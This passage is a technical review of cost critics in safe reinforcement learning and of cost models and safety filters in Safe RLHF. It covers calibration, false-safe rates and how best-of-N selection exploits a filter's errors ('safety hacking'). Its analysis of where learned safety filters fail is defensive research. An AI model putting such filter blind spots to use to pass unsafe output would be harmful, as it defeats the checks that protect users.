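4. If the critic's last estimate was too low, the algorithm raises β, and if it was too high, it lowers β. A further factor, γⁿ, shrinks β as the number of updates n grows, so the artificial cost eventually fades out.
5. A cap on the size of each policy update keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the stored states.

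Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running with a speed limit, using six random seeds per method. MICE broke the cost limit much less than the methods it was compared with and earned similar or better reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's bias also moved close to zero.

In one of their checks, they replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A bigger safety margin isn't necessarily safer, and this result suggests that much of the intrinsic cost's benefit comes from raising the estimate in the right places.

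Step 4 is the weak point because the algorithm needs the true value to know whether an estimate was too low, and nobody has that value. Gao and colleagues substitute the discounted cost along runs sampled from the current policy, which works well for common violations but can miss rare ones. If a policy causes a serious accident in one run out of 1,000, a sample of 30 runs has a 97 percent chance of containing no accident. Any positive estimate for that accident then looks too high, and the algorithm lowers β when it should raise it. The memory has a similar gap, since it holds only dangers that the robot has already met.

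The MICE paper also proves three theorems. One bounds how much the expected total cost, including the artificial cost, can rise from one policy to another. Another shows that the critic converges to the correct value, but it assumes a finite number of states, a lookup table instead of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state. The third bounds the worst-case cost of the updated policy. With the paper's settings (γ = 0.99 and an update cap of 0.01), that bound is the cost limit, minus the artificial cost, plus about 1,400 times ε, where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. If ε is 0.1, the extra term is 140. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 100, so the bound would rule out very little.

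### Training the critic to err upwards

Bharadhwaj and colleagues change the training objective itself. They reverse the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps reward estimates low for unfamiliar actions, so that it raises cost estimates. Besides fitting the usual targets, the new objective raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. These two effects cancel where the policy and the data agree, so the correction is strongest for unfamiliar actions and does little for a familiar action whose rare failures haven't yet occurred.

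In five simulated tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. A competing method that used an ensemble of critics also reached almost zero failures, but much later. Quite a few failures occurred even when the permitted failure probability was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

The way the system uses its critic may add to the problem. At each step it draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It is again picking the lowest noisy estimate, now from up to 100 instead of three. In the earlier illustration, the lowest of 100 estimates is 8.04 on average, almost the full error of 2 below the true cost. The upward push in training has to be large enough to offset this underestimate.

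Other versions raise different estimates. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) pushes the estimates for unsafe actions, and for actions absent from the recordings, above a chosen threshold. The justification is that overestimates there do little harm, because the policy will avoid those actions anyway. That is reasonable for actions known to be unsafe, but raising the estimates for unfamiliar actions can also rule out a safer manoeuvre that nobody recorded. Guo and colleagues raise the estimates for whatever actions the current policy would take, including familiar ones. If the policy matches the recordings, this amounts to adding a constant to every target, much like the fixed amounts that did badly in the MICE experiment.

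### Upper bounds from ensembles

An ensemble is a group of critics trained for the same task. Wu and colleagues replace the single cost estimate with

$$\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation}$$

taken over the group. If four critics output 8, 9, 10 and 13, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so k = 2 gives 13.7. Where data are scarce the critics tend to disagree, which raises the estimate and steers the policy away. On the two tasks where SAC-Lag had underestimated cost, this version's estimates were generally above the measured cost, and the policy kept to its limit better.

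The margin reduces reward because it rules out some policies that meet the limit. With a limit of 25 and a margin of 4, training rejects a policy whose true cost is 23. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty term that stabilizes training near one policy. The system then gathers more data about that policy, so the critics' estimates differ less and the margin shrinks. With this addition, k = 0.5 was enough on the same two tasks.

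There are simpler ways to use a group of critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates and calls this a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely. Li and colleagues train each critic to predict a range of possible costs, pool the predictions and discard the lowest.

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of possible error, so they can't correct an error that every critic shares. If five critics output 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 when the true cost is 10, the formula with k = 2 gives 2.13. The critics in Wu and colleagues' method can easily share an error because they have the same design and learn from the same data, differing only in their random starting weights. If the data contain 500 attempts at a dangerous action that all ended without incident, each critic learns to rate the action as safe.

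Gao and colleagues found signs of this on two navigation tasks. They trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks. Wu and colleagues expect their critics to become more accurate as they disagree less. That may happen when the new data include the relevant failures, but falling disagreement alone isn't evidence that accuracy has improved.

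### The case against high estimates

*Safety Modulation* addresses the opposite problem, critics that overestimate future cost. Such a critic can keep a robot from exploring, so the robot never learns its task. The method therefore penalizes large outputs when training the critic and caps the critic's estimates at the cost limit of 25. Training starts with a limit of 50, which falls to 25 over the first 50 rounds, because an inaccurate early critic might otherwise penalize the robot too much.

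Although the penalty's weight is only 0.1, it can make estimates of distant risks much too low. For a target y, the critic minimises (Q − y)² + 0.1Q², so its best output is y/1.1, about 9 percent too low. This error compounds because, with γ = 0.99, each step back from a collision multiplies the estimate by 0.99/1.1, or 0.9. For a certain collision 20 steps ahead, a critic that fits this objective exactly outputs 0.11, while the correct discounted value is 0.82.

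This didn't lead to large violations in the experiments, where average costs on six navigation tasks stayed close to the limit. One likely reason is that the method adds the estimate to the cost the robot has already incurred in that run. The simulator measures the incurred cost exactly, so the penalty rises as the robot nears its limit even if the forecast is poor. The critic also avoids one source of bias, because its target averages the estimates over the policy's possible actions instead of taking the lowest estimate. In the three-action illustration, that average is correctly 10 until the policy begins to favour the underestimated actions.

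When *Safety Modulation* removed the penalty on large outputs, reward was lower for much of training but ended at a similar level, and results varied more between runs. This is evidence that the penalty steadies training, but not that critics overestimate cost, because the experiment didn't compare estimated costs with measured ones. Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues made that comparison and found underestimation, so their results are better evidence about the direction of the error. The worry about reward is still justified, because a robot can stay safe by not moving and then do nothing useful.

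### Conservative does not mean calibrated

A critic is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, and conservative if it errs only by overestimating risk. For example, if the true risks range from 0.1 to 40 percent, a critic that assigns every state a 50 percent risk is conservative but badly calibrated.

A critic can also be conservative on average and still underestimate the cost of the most dangerous state. Suppose 99 states have a true cost of 0 and the critic scores each 1, while a hundredth state has a true cost of 50 and the critic scores it 10. On average, the critic is about 0.6 too high, so a plot of its average bias would look reassuring. Conservative Q-learning can have this problem because its guarantee covers the expected value under the policy, which is an average, and not the value of each action in each state.

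In tests by Guo and colleagues, CPQ, a method that trains a deliberately pessimistic cost critic, was much too cautious in one task and badly unsafe in another. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, its policy incurred no cost but earned far less reward than the worst run in the recordings. In a running task with a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, its cost was almost 15 times the limit. The tests come from the developers of a competing method, and they measure the policy, not the critic. CPQ also changes how the reward critic learns, so the tests don't show whether the cost critic caused these results. Finding out would require comparing the cost critic's scores with measured costs, with a separate comparison for the dangerous states.

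## How well do cost models learned from human judgements detect harm?

Testers can check a cost critic against measured costs, but they can check a chat assistant's cost model only against people's judgements of text, and people often disagree.

Most work on cost models learned from human judgements starts from Safe RLHF, a method Dai and colleagues published in 2023. They tested it on a small language model, but later papers reuse its loss function, data and trained models.

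### How judgements become a score

Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers to each question. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. They then compared the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harm. For each pair, the cost model's training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr)$$

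Here y_w is the more harmful answer, y_l is the less harmful one, and C is the model's score. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other two are small when harmful answers score above zero and safe ones score below zero.

Rankings alone can't determine which score separates safe answers from harmful ones, because adding the same number to every score changes no comparison. The safety labels set that boundary at zero. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the boundary, so σ(C) is the predicted probability that people would rank an answer with score C as more harmful than the imagined one. This probability is 88 percent for a score of 2 and 99.3 percent for a score of 5.

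The score is therefore closer to a degree of confidence than to an amount of harm. Training on rankings tends to give worse answers higher scores, but it doesn't ensure that a score of 10 means twice as much harm as a score of 5, so an average of these scores is hard to interpret.

### Accuracy and disagreement

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds and tested it on held-out judgements:

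| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct safe/harmful label | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Correct ranking of a pair | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

The drop in the first row probably reflects harder test cases. From the second round on, researchers attacked the assistant to find prompts that drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data. They also trained and tested another cost model on balanced data from all three rounds, and it labelled 85.83 percent of answers correctly. That figure is better to quote than the first round's 95.62 percent.

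The raters agreed with each other on safety only 66.53 percent of the time, so a ranking accuracy of about 75 percent is less poor than it looks beside the 50 percent that guessing would achieve. The 66.53 percent figure probably refers to rankings, since Dai and colleagues compare it with 61.65 percent agreement when raters gave a single overall preference.

This disagreement limits how often any model can match a rater. If each rater independently ranks a pair correctly with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate of 0.6653 therefore equals p² + (1 − p)², which gives p ≈ 0.79. Even a perfect model would then match a single rater only about 79 percent of the time, and 74 to 76 percent is not far below that.

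The assumption that labelling errors are independent is optimistic. If no crowdworker recognises that a confident answer recommends a dangerous drug dose, they all make the same mistake. The model learns that mistake, and a test against their labels scores it as correct.

Crowdworkers also labelled the assistant's answers to a separate set of evaluation prompts. They judged 53.08 percent of answers harmful before training and 2.45 percent after the third round. This is good evidence that the cost model gave useful guidance, but it measures the policy rather than the cost model directly, and the evaluation labels can share the training labels' blind spots.

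### What the same error rate means before and after training

An accuracy of 86 percent has very different consequences once harmful answers become rare. As an illustration, suppose a cost model errs on 14 percent of harmful answers and on 14 percent of safe ones. Dai and colleagues' harm rates then give the following counts per 10,000 answers:

| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
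| Harmful answers | 5,308 | 245 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 4,565 | 211 |
| Safe answers flagged | 657 | 1,366 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 87% | 13% |
| Harmful answers accepted | 743 | 34 |
| Share of accepted answers that are harmful | 16% | 0.4% |

The false-safe rate, the share of harmful answers that the model calls safe, is 14 percent in both columns. The other figures differ because the policy changed. A developer could truthfully report that 99.6 percent of accepted answers are safe, but 97.55 percent of answers would be safe even without a cost model. Staff who review the alarms would find about six false ones for every real one, and might start to ignore them.

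Assuming a constant false-safe rate is also optimistic. Training pushes the policy away from answers with high cost scores, so the harmful answers that remain are more likely to be ones the cost model misses. In the extreme case, training removes every answer the cost model would flag, so all the remaining harmful answers have scores below zero. The false-safe rate is then 100 percent, even though harm is rare and the cost model has not changed. Measuring the rate on answers from the untrained assistant would still give 14 percent.

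Some results from Peng and colleagues fit this pattern. They scored the published Safe RLHF assistant with the published cost model and, on a largely different set of prompts, with GPT-4:

| Answers rated unsafe | Cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 56% | 76% |
| After Safe RLHF | 9% | 49% |
| After Peng and colleagues' method | 4% | 28% |

Safe RLHF removed 83 percent of unsafe answers according to the cost model's scores, but 36 percent according to GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and the prompts in its evaluation may have been harder, so the table doesn't prove that the assistant learned to produce harm the cost model misses. It does show that a low score from the cost model used in training can give an outsider little information about how another judge would rate answers to other prompts.

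### When the average hides the worst answers

The "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues describe can also hide rare but extreme failures. Suppose 99 percent of an assistant's answers score −5 and 1 percent score +100. The average is

$$0.99\times(-5)+0.01\times100=-3.95$$

This meets even Dai and colleagues' stricter limit of −3. HC-RLHF, a variant that adds a statistical guarantee, would make it more certain that the average is below the limit, but an average below the limit can still include harmful responses.

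*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraining the whole distribution of costs instead. Its method, RAD, compares the policy with a reference policy, normally the assistant before safety training. For each policy, Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of its answers don't exceed, so 99 percent of answers have a cost of Q(0.99) or less. If the new policy's Q(q) is lower than or equal to the reference policy's at every q, the new policy is at least as safe at every level of severity, judging by the scores. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

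Full dominance is too strict to train on directly, so RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

At each position, the formula takes the drop in the new policy's cost, or zero if the cost has risen. It then averages these amounts with weights w. Chittepu and colleagues set the required improvement κ to 10.

With equal weights, the RAD constraint is no stricter than a limit on average cost, because any policy that lowers average cost by κ also satisfies it. It can also be looser. Suppose κ is 10, every answer from the reference policy costs 0, and 99 percent of the new policy's answers cost −11 while 1 percent cost +100. The measured improvement is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which satisfies the constraint because the rise to +100 counts as zero instead of as a loss. The average cost is −9.89, so the corresponding average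 limit of −10 would reject this policy.

The protection comes from unequal weights. If w covers only the worst 1 percent of answers, the comparison is between 100 and 0, the improvement is zero, and the policy fails. This weighting corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction. Chittepu and colleagues show that RAD can represent a family of such risk measures. They guarantee that the risk score falls by κ if the new policy is nowhere worse than the reference, and they report that such worsening typically approaches zero as training converges.

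They trained seven versions of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared them with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified 93 percent of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 88 to 97 percent for the RAD versions, with the CVaR version highest. Two of the seven, including the one with equal weights, did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a much lower cost in the tail, which it is designed to reduce. Its helpfulness scores were also lower.

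A test on HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, is more informative than the evaluation in which the training signal also served as the judge. In the HarmBench test, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. The version that weights the tail exponentially won 28 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. The CVaR version won 29 percent and lost 25 percent, and the version with equal weights lost slightly more often than it won. The results varied considerably between the three training runs of each version, so this is modest evidence that giving more weight to the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts.

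RAD addresses the averaging gap, but neither RAD nor the penalty that Peng and colleagues use can detect a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe.

### Do rankings make a cost model too strict?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* faults the way Safe RLHF learns its scores, mainly arguing that rankings overwhelm safety labels as the number of answers grows. K answers to one question yield K(K − 1)/2 pairwise rankings but only K safety labels, so five answers give ten rankings and five labels. The paper's toy example fixes a very safe answer's score at −0.9 and assumes that raters always rank a second safe answer as more harmful. With ten rankings and five labels, the second answer's score settles at about +0.1, on the harmful side of zero.

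That count doesn't match the loss function that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula adds two label terms for every pair, so an answer that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. Labels therefore keep pace with rankings however many answers there are. With one label term for the second answer per ranking, the toy example balances where

$$\sigma(C)=1-\sigma(C+0.9)$$

The solution is C = −0.45 regardless of the number of pairs, which is on the safe side of zero. The example also depends on fixing the first answer's score at −0.9. In real training that score can fall too, so both safe answers can score below zero in the right order. The cost model may still misjudge safe answers, but this argument doesn't prove that learning from rankings makes such errors unavoidable.

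The paper also criticizes how the Safe RLHF cost model handles keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith. The model scores this answer at 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gives an unsafe score to a refusal that calls an attack on government databases dangerous and unethical. These examples are plausible, but they were chosen to support the criticism.

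The proposed replacement is a classifier that uses no rankings. It is built from Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning the last six layers and adding an output between 0 and 1. The training data are 2,500 question-and-answer pairs with human labels. They include harmless answers that contain alarming words and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a forbidden request. Any content that could assist misuse counts as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intention.

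Human experts then checked the answers that each cost model accepted out of 1,000. CS-RLHF is the paper's name for an assistant trained with the new classifier:

| Answers from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

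The new classifier accepts far more safe answers than the old model, which benefits users, but it is no better at keeping harmful answers out. The harmful share of accepted answers is about the same for both models, and the new classifier accepted 72 harmful answers from the Safe RLHF assistant, compared with 8 for the old model.

These counts also give a lower bound on the new classifier's false-safe rate. It rejected 214 of the Safe RLHF assistant's answers. Even if all 214 were harmful, it missed 72 of 286 harmful answers, or 25 percent. For the CS-RLHF assistant's answers, the lower bound is 35 percent. The paper's figure of about 92 percent agreement with human judgement corresponds to the share of accepted answers that experts confirmed as safe, which does not measure how many harmful answers the classifier catches.

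The old model's results also look odd. It accepted only 9 percent of the Safe RLHF assistant's answers here, whereas the published Safe RLHF cost model accepted 91 percent in Peng and colleagues' test. Jailbreak prompts could explain part of the difference, but a reviewer should first check that both groups used the same model version and cut-off.

On XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the new classifier gave Safe RLHF's answers a score of 0.91, the old model gave them 0.07, and human judges gave them 0.89. The classifier's score was slightly higher than the human score because it approved some answers that people did not.

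Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost signal, but it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did, possibly because a yes-or-no label gives little information about which of two harmful answers is better. CS-RLHF did better with a classifier, but it also changed the data and the penalty, and the paper leaves separating these effects to future work. Comparing the complete systems, people judged CS-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455.

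### What "certifiable" covers

The certificate in CS-RLHF concerns the penalty. Instead of adjusting a multiplier λ during training, the method fixes it and maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\{\hat J_C(\pi)-d,\;0\}$$

where the hat again marks an estimate. The penalty applies only while average estimated cost exceeds the limit d. The paper proves that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is short. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would lose more than R in penalties, so it would end up below zero, and a policy that respects the limit would beat it. The last step assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can range from −R to R, as the theorem allows, λ has to be twice as large.

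The theorem covers the learned classifier's average score, not individual answers or actual harm. It also applies to the best possible policy, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to find.

The required λ can also be impractically large. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and λ is 30, ε is one third. With costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5, the theorem then guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.83. In the paper's tests, a λ of 30 did move all the answers into the region classified as safe, but it made them much less helpful. The experiments otherwise used a moderate value chosen by trial and error.

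A second guarantee does apply to single answers. The system generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for excess cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. However, the cost is still the classifier's score, and choosing by reward among answers with good scores creates a separate risk.

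### How selection favours the filter's mistakes

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common procedure that generates N answers, discards those that fail a learned safety filter, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean that the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any change to the assistant or the filter.

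Suppose the filter accepts every safe answer and one kind of harmful answer, which makes up 1 percent of what the assistant writes. Suppose also that the reward model prefers the harmful kind. The procedure then returns a harmful answer whenever the N candidates contain at least one, with probability

$$1-0.99^N$$

That is 1 percent for a single candidate, 63 percent for 100 and over 99 percent for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. The result depends on which group has the highest reward scores, not on either group's average score.

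In a simulated example, harmful accepted answers were rare and truly worse than safe ones, but their reward scores had five times as much random error, so they supplied most of the extreme scores. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3 percent with one candidate to 99.96 percent with 8,192. Choosing at random among accepted answers kept the rate near its starting level.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful test prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked them with the reward model from Safe RLHF. They used HarmBench's classifier as the ground truth for safety. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with one candidate to 13.4 percent with 256.

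With 256 candidates, 1.6 percent of returned answers were unsafe because the filter had left no safe alternative. In another 11.7 percent of cases, a safe answer was available, but an unsafe one was returned because it had a higher reward score. A different safety filter produced the same pattern with a smaller overall increase.

When Skywork-Reward-V2 replaced the Safe RLHF reward model, with the same answers and filter, the trend reversed and the unsafe share fell from 9.1 to 6.8 percent. This is likely because Safe RLHF labels helpfulness and harm separately. Its reward model learns only helpfulness, so it can score a detailed harmful answer above a refusal, as in the serial-killer example. Safe RLHF relies on the cost model to penalize harm, so once a harmful answer has passed the filter, its harmfulness no longer counts against it.

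One alternative is to keep the cost in the final ranking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* ranks answers by reward minus λ times cost, and sets λ on a small sample of prompts so that the average cost meets the limit. This helps with borderline answers, but when a harmful answer has a strongly negative cost score, subtracting the cost raises its ranking score.

Wachi and colleagues instead limit how strongly the selection may favour high rewards. Let u be the unsafe share among accepted answers, and let D measure how concentrated the selection is. D is 1 for a random choice among accepted answers and 2 if the procedure picks at random from half of them and ignores the rest. Then

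$$\bigl|P(\text{unsafe answer returned})-u\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{(D-1)\,u\,(1-u)}$$

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips the reward scores to a fixed range and draws an answer at random, favouring higher scores. This keeps D below 1 + range/β, where β is a setting, however many candidates there are. For a range of 4 and β = 1, D is at most 5. If 1 percent of accepted answers are unsafe, the bound is 21 percent, which is far better than near certainty but still 21 times the starting rate.

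The method kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level with the Safe RLHF reward model. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7 percent, against 6.8 percent for taking the top answer, because the method made less use of a reward model that happened to score safe answers higher. The bound also doesn't cover systems that revise their answers in response to the scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such systems could exploit the filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

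The assistants, cost models and safety filters in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. A larger cost model may detect more disguised harm, but a larger assistant may also write harmful answers that are harder to detect.

To use the bound, a developer has to estimate u by having people judge a random sample of the answers that the filter accepted. That sample can easily miss the few answers with the highest reward scores, which are the ones the procedure returns. People should therefore also judge a separate sample of returned answers, drawn with the same number of candidates that the released system will use.

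## How can a reviewer compare estimated risk with what happens?

A cost critic for a control task predicts something that a reviewer can observe. If it gives a warehouse robot a 2 percent chance of hitting someone in the next minute, the reviewer can let a simulated robot run for a minute many times and count the collisions. The basic test has four steps:

1. Fix the policy, including every filter and backup that can change an action.
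2. Choose a set of states, and record the critic's estimate for each one and the action it scored.
3. Run many rollouts from each state. Each rollout starts with the scored action and then follows the fixed policy.
4. Calculate from the rollouts the quantity that the critic should estimate, over the same horizon and with the same discount, and compare the two.

A mistake in the fourth step can make an accurate critic look inaccurate. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability that a system reaches its goal without failing, using a critic with a fixed discount factor. The paper compares the true probability with estimates made with and without a correction for the discount. Without the correction, even a perfectly trained critic's estimate would differ from the count.

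The third step is hard outside a simulator because researchers can't reload the same state many times. They can't put a physical robot back into exactly the same skid, for example. They therefore often run the policy once and label every state in the run by what happened afterwards. This hindsight label is a yes or no instead of a frequency, so a reviewer has to pool many states with similar estimates before comparing the estimates with outcomes.

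### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a reviewer runs 1,000 rollouts from each of five states and regards any risk above 5 percent as unsafe. These numbers are invented:

| State | Estimated risk | Collisions in 1,000 rollouts | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| B | 0.3% | 30 | 3% |
| C | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| D | 2% | 200 | 20% |
| E | 4% | 400 | 40% |

Signed error is the estimate minus the measured value, so a negative number means the critic underestimates risk. Here it averages −13.3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues plotted signed error over training to show that their critics' estimates were too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a reviewer should also calculate the average for the dangerous states alone.

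An estimator ranks well if it gives riskier cases higher estimates. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Random estimates give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The critic in the table has an AUROC of 1 even though every estimate is ten times too low, because C, D and E all have higher estimates than A and B.

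AUROC also depends on what counts as a case. If the reviewer compares individual runs that ended in a collision with those that didn't, the same critic scores only about 0.80. A critic that estimated all five risks exactly would also score 0.80, because runs from the same state can end differently by chance.

A calibration curve groups cases by estimated risk and plots how often each group fails. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the estimated and observed rates, which is 13.3 points in the table. When failures are rare, a small ECE is weak evidence that a critic can identify them. If one run in 1,000 fails, a critic that always outputs zero has an ECE of only 0.1 points but misses every failure.

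The false-safe rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that the estimator classifies as safe. With a cut-off of 5 percent, the critic in the table classifies C, D and E as safe, so its false-safe rate is 100 percent. With a cut-off of 0.5 percent, the rate is zero and there are no false alarms. A critic that ranks cases well but understates their risk can therefore still be a good filter, if someone has measured where the cut-off should be.

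*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows how low that cut-off may have to be. In one test, a robot tilted a filled bottle of rice 50 times, and the model's predicted probabilities of a spill did not match the true risk. The researchers then used recorded failures to choose a cut-off that would let through about 12 percent of unsafe runs. For a controller that relied on camera images, that cut-off was a predicted failure probability of 0.02. Such a strict cut-off also blocks harmless actions. The camera-based controller let the robot pour from an empty bottle only 18 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a controller with additional sensors, whose cut-off was 0.24.

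Setting a cut-off without measured outcomes is risky. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a learned safety score to select recordings for training a policy. When the cut-off came from preferences between recordings instead of safety labels, the resulting policy was safe on only four of 15 tasks.

Developers can also correct the estimates themselves. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies temperature scaling, which divides the raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. On 1,000 test examples from one training run, this reduced the ECE of predicted collision risk from 0.072 to 0.052. The AUROC stayed at 0.887 because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested several correction methods on two kinds of car and a cart that balances a pole, all controlled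 from images. The uncorrected predictors were overconfident in whichever outcome they predicted, and correction consistently reduced the ECE, even for predictions far into the future.

A calibration curve makes sense only if the output is a probability. The EigenSafe score of Jang and colleagues predicts only the ratio between two actions' chances of long-term survival, so a reviewer can compare it with the ratio between the shares of long rollouts that survive after each action. Developers mainly use the sign of a hazard critic's output, so the natural measures for it are the false-safe rate and the false-alarm rate.

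### How often FOCAL's hazard critic was wrong

Keswani and colleagues measured both rates for FOCAL, their method for learning from recorded data. They ran the trained policies on five tasks and compared the critic's verdict on every action the policy took, feasible or infeasible, with a hindsight label. The label marked a step as unsafe if any cost occurred at that step or later in the episode.

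| Task | Steps | Unsafe steps judged feasible | Safe steps judged infeasible | Feasible verdicts followed by a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 0% |

The third column is the false-safe rate. The paper calls it the false-positive rate because "positive" there means feasible. In other papers, "positive" means unsafe and the same error is a false negative, so a reviewer should check the definition before comparing figures.

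The third and last columns differ because they divide by different totals. The AntCircle figures imply that about 263 of every 1,000 steps were unsafe and that the critic classified 58 of those, or 22.1 percent, as feasible. It also classified 507 safe steps as feasible, so the 58 errors make up 10.3 percent of all the steps it classified as feasible.

Despite these errors, FOCAL's policy met the cost limit on every task in the evaluation. On AntCircle, its average cost was about 3.8 per episode, against a limit of 5. But meeting the limit is weak evidence that the critic is accurate, because a limit on average cost allows some violations, and training restrains the policy not only through the critic but also by keeping its actions close to those in the recordings.

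The robots committed no violations on AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity, so all of the critic's feasible verdicts were correct. They would also have been correct if the critic had judged every step feasible. These runs therefore give evidence only about false alarms, of which SwimmerVelocity had about 4,000. To measure how often the critic misses violations, a reviewer would need to produce some, for example by starting the robot closer to danger or disturbing its actions.

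The hindsight labels complicate the other three tasks. FOCAL's critic is meant to estimate whether any policy could avoid a violation from a given state, but the label depends on what this particular policy did next. Suppose a robot starts an episode in a safe position and makes a careless move 300 steps later. All 300 earlier steps are then labeled unsafe, and rating any of them feasible counts as an error, even though a better policy would have stayed safe. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates reflect the policy's later actions as well as the critic. The true false-safe rate on AntCircle could be lower than 22.1 percent, or higher if the policy escaped dangerous states by luck.

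A reviewer with a simulator can test an estimator's verdict that a state is "feasible" or "infeasible". If the system is deterministic, a single safe rollout from that state disproves an "infeasible" verdict. Disproving a "feasible" verdict is harder, because the reviewer must show that no policy could have avoided the violation. The reviewer can approximate this by having several policies, or a planning program, try to avoid the violation from the same state. If they all fail, the verdict was probably wrong.

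The careless move also shows why counting steps overstates the evidence. One mistake produced 300 unsafe labels, and the critic's predictions on neighbouring steps are usually similar too. If each CarCircle episode lasted 300 steps, the 6,000 steps came from only 20 episodes. The reviewer should count episodes when judging how much evidence a test provides.

The paper also leaves a discrepancy in its CarCircle results unexplained. The main results give an average cost of 0.00, but the check's figures imply that about 16 percent of steps came before a violation. The check may have used different runs. A developer should report the policy's cost and the critic's error rates from the same episodes so that a reviewer can compare them.

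### Which states to test

The weakest test compares predicted and actual cost on the data used to train the predictor. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) recorded this comparison on its training batches over the first million interactions in simulated running tasks. In two of the tasks, the actual cost was zero for a long time and then began to rise, and the predictions followed the change. The cost in these tasks depended on speed, which varies continuously. The paper's other tasks are simulated battles in which units are lost permanently, and it lists the share of such losses that the predictor catches as something still to measure.

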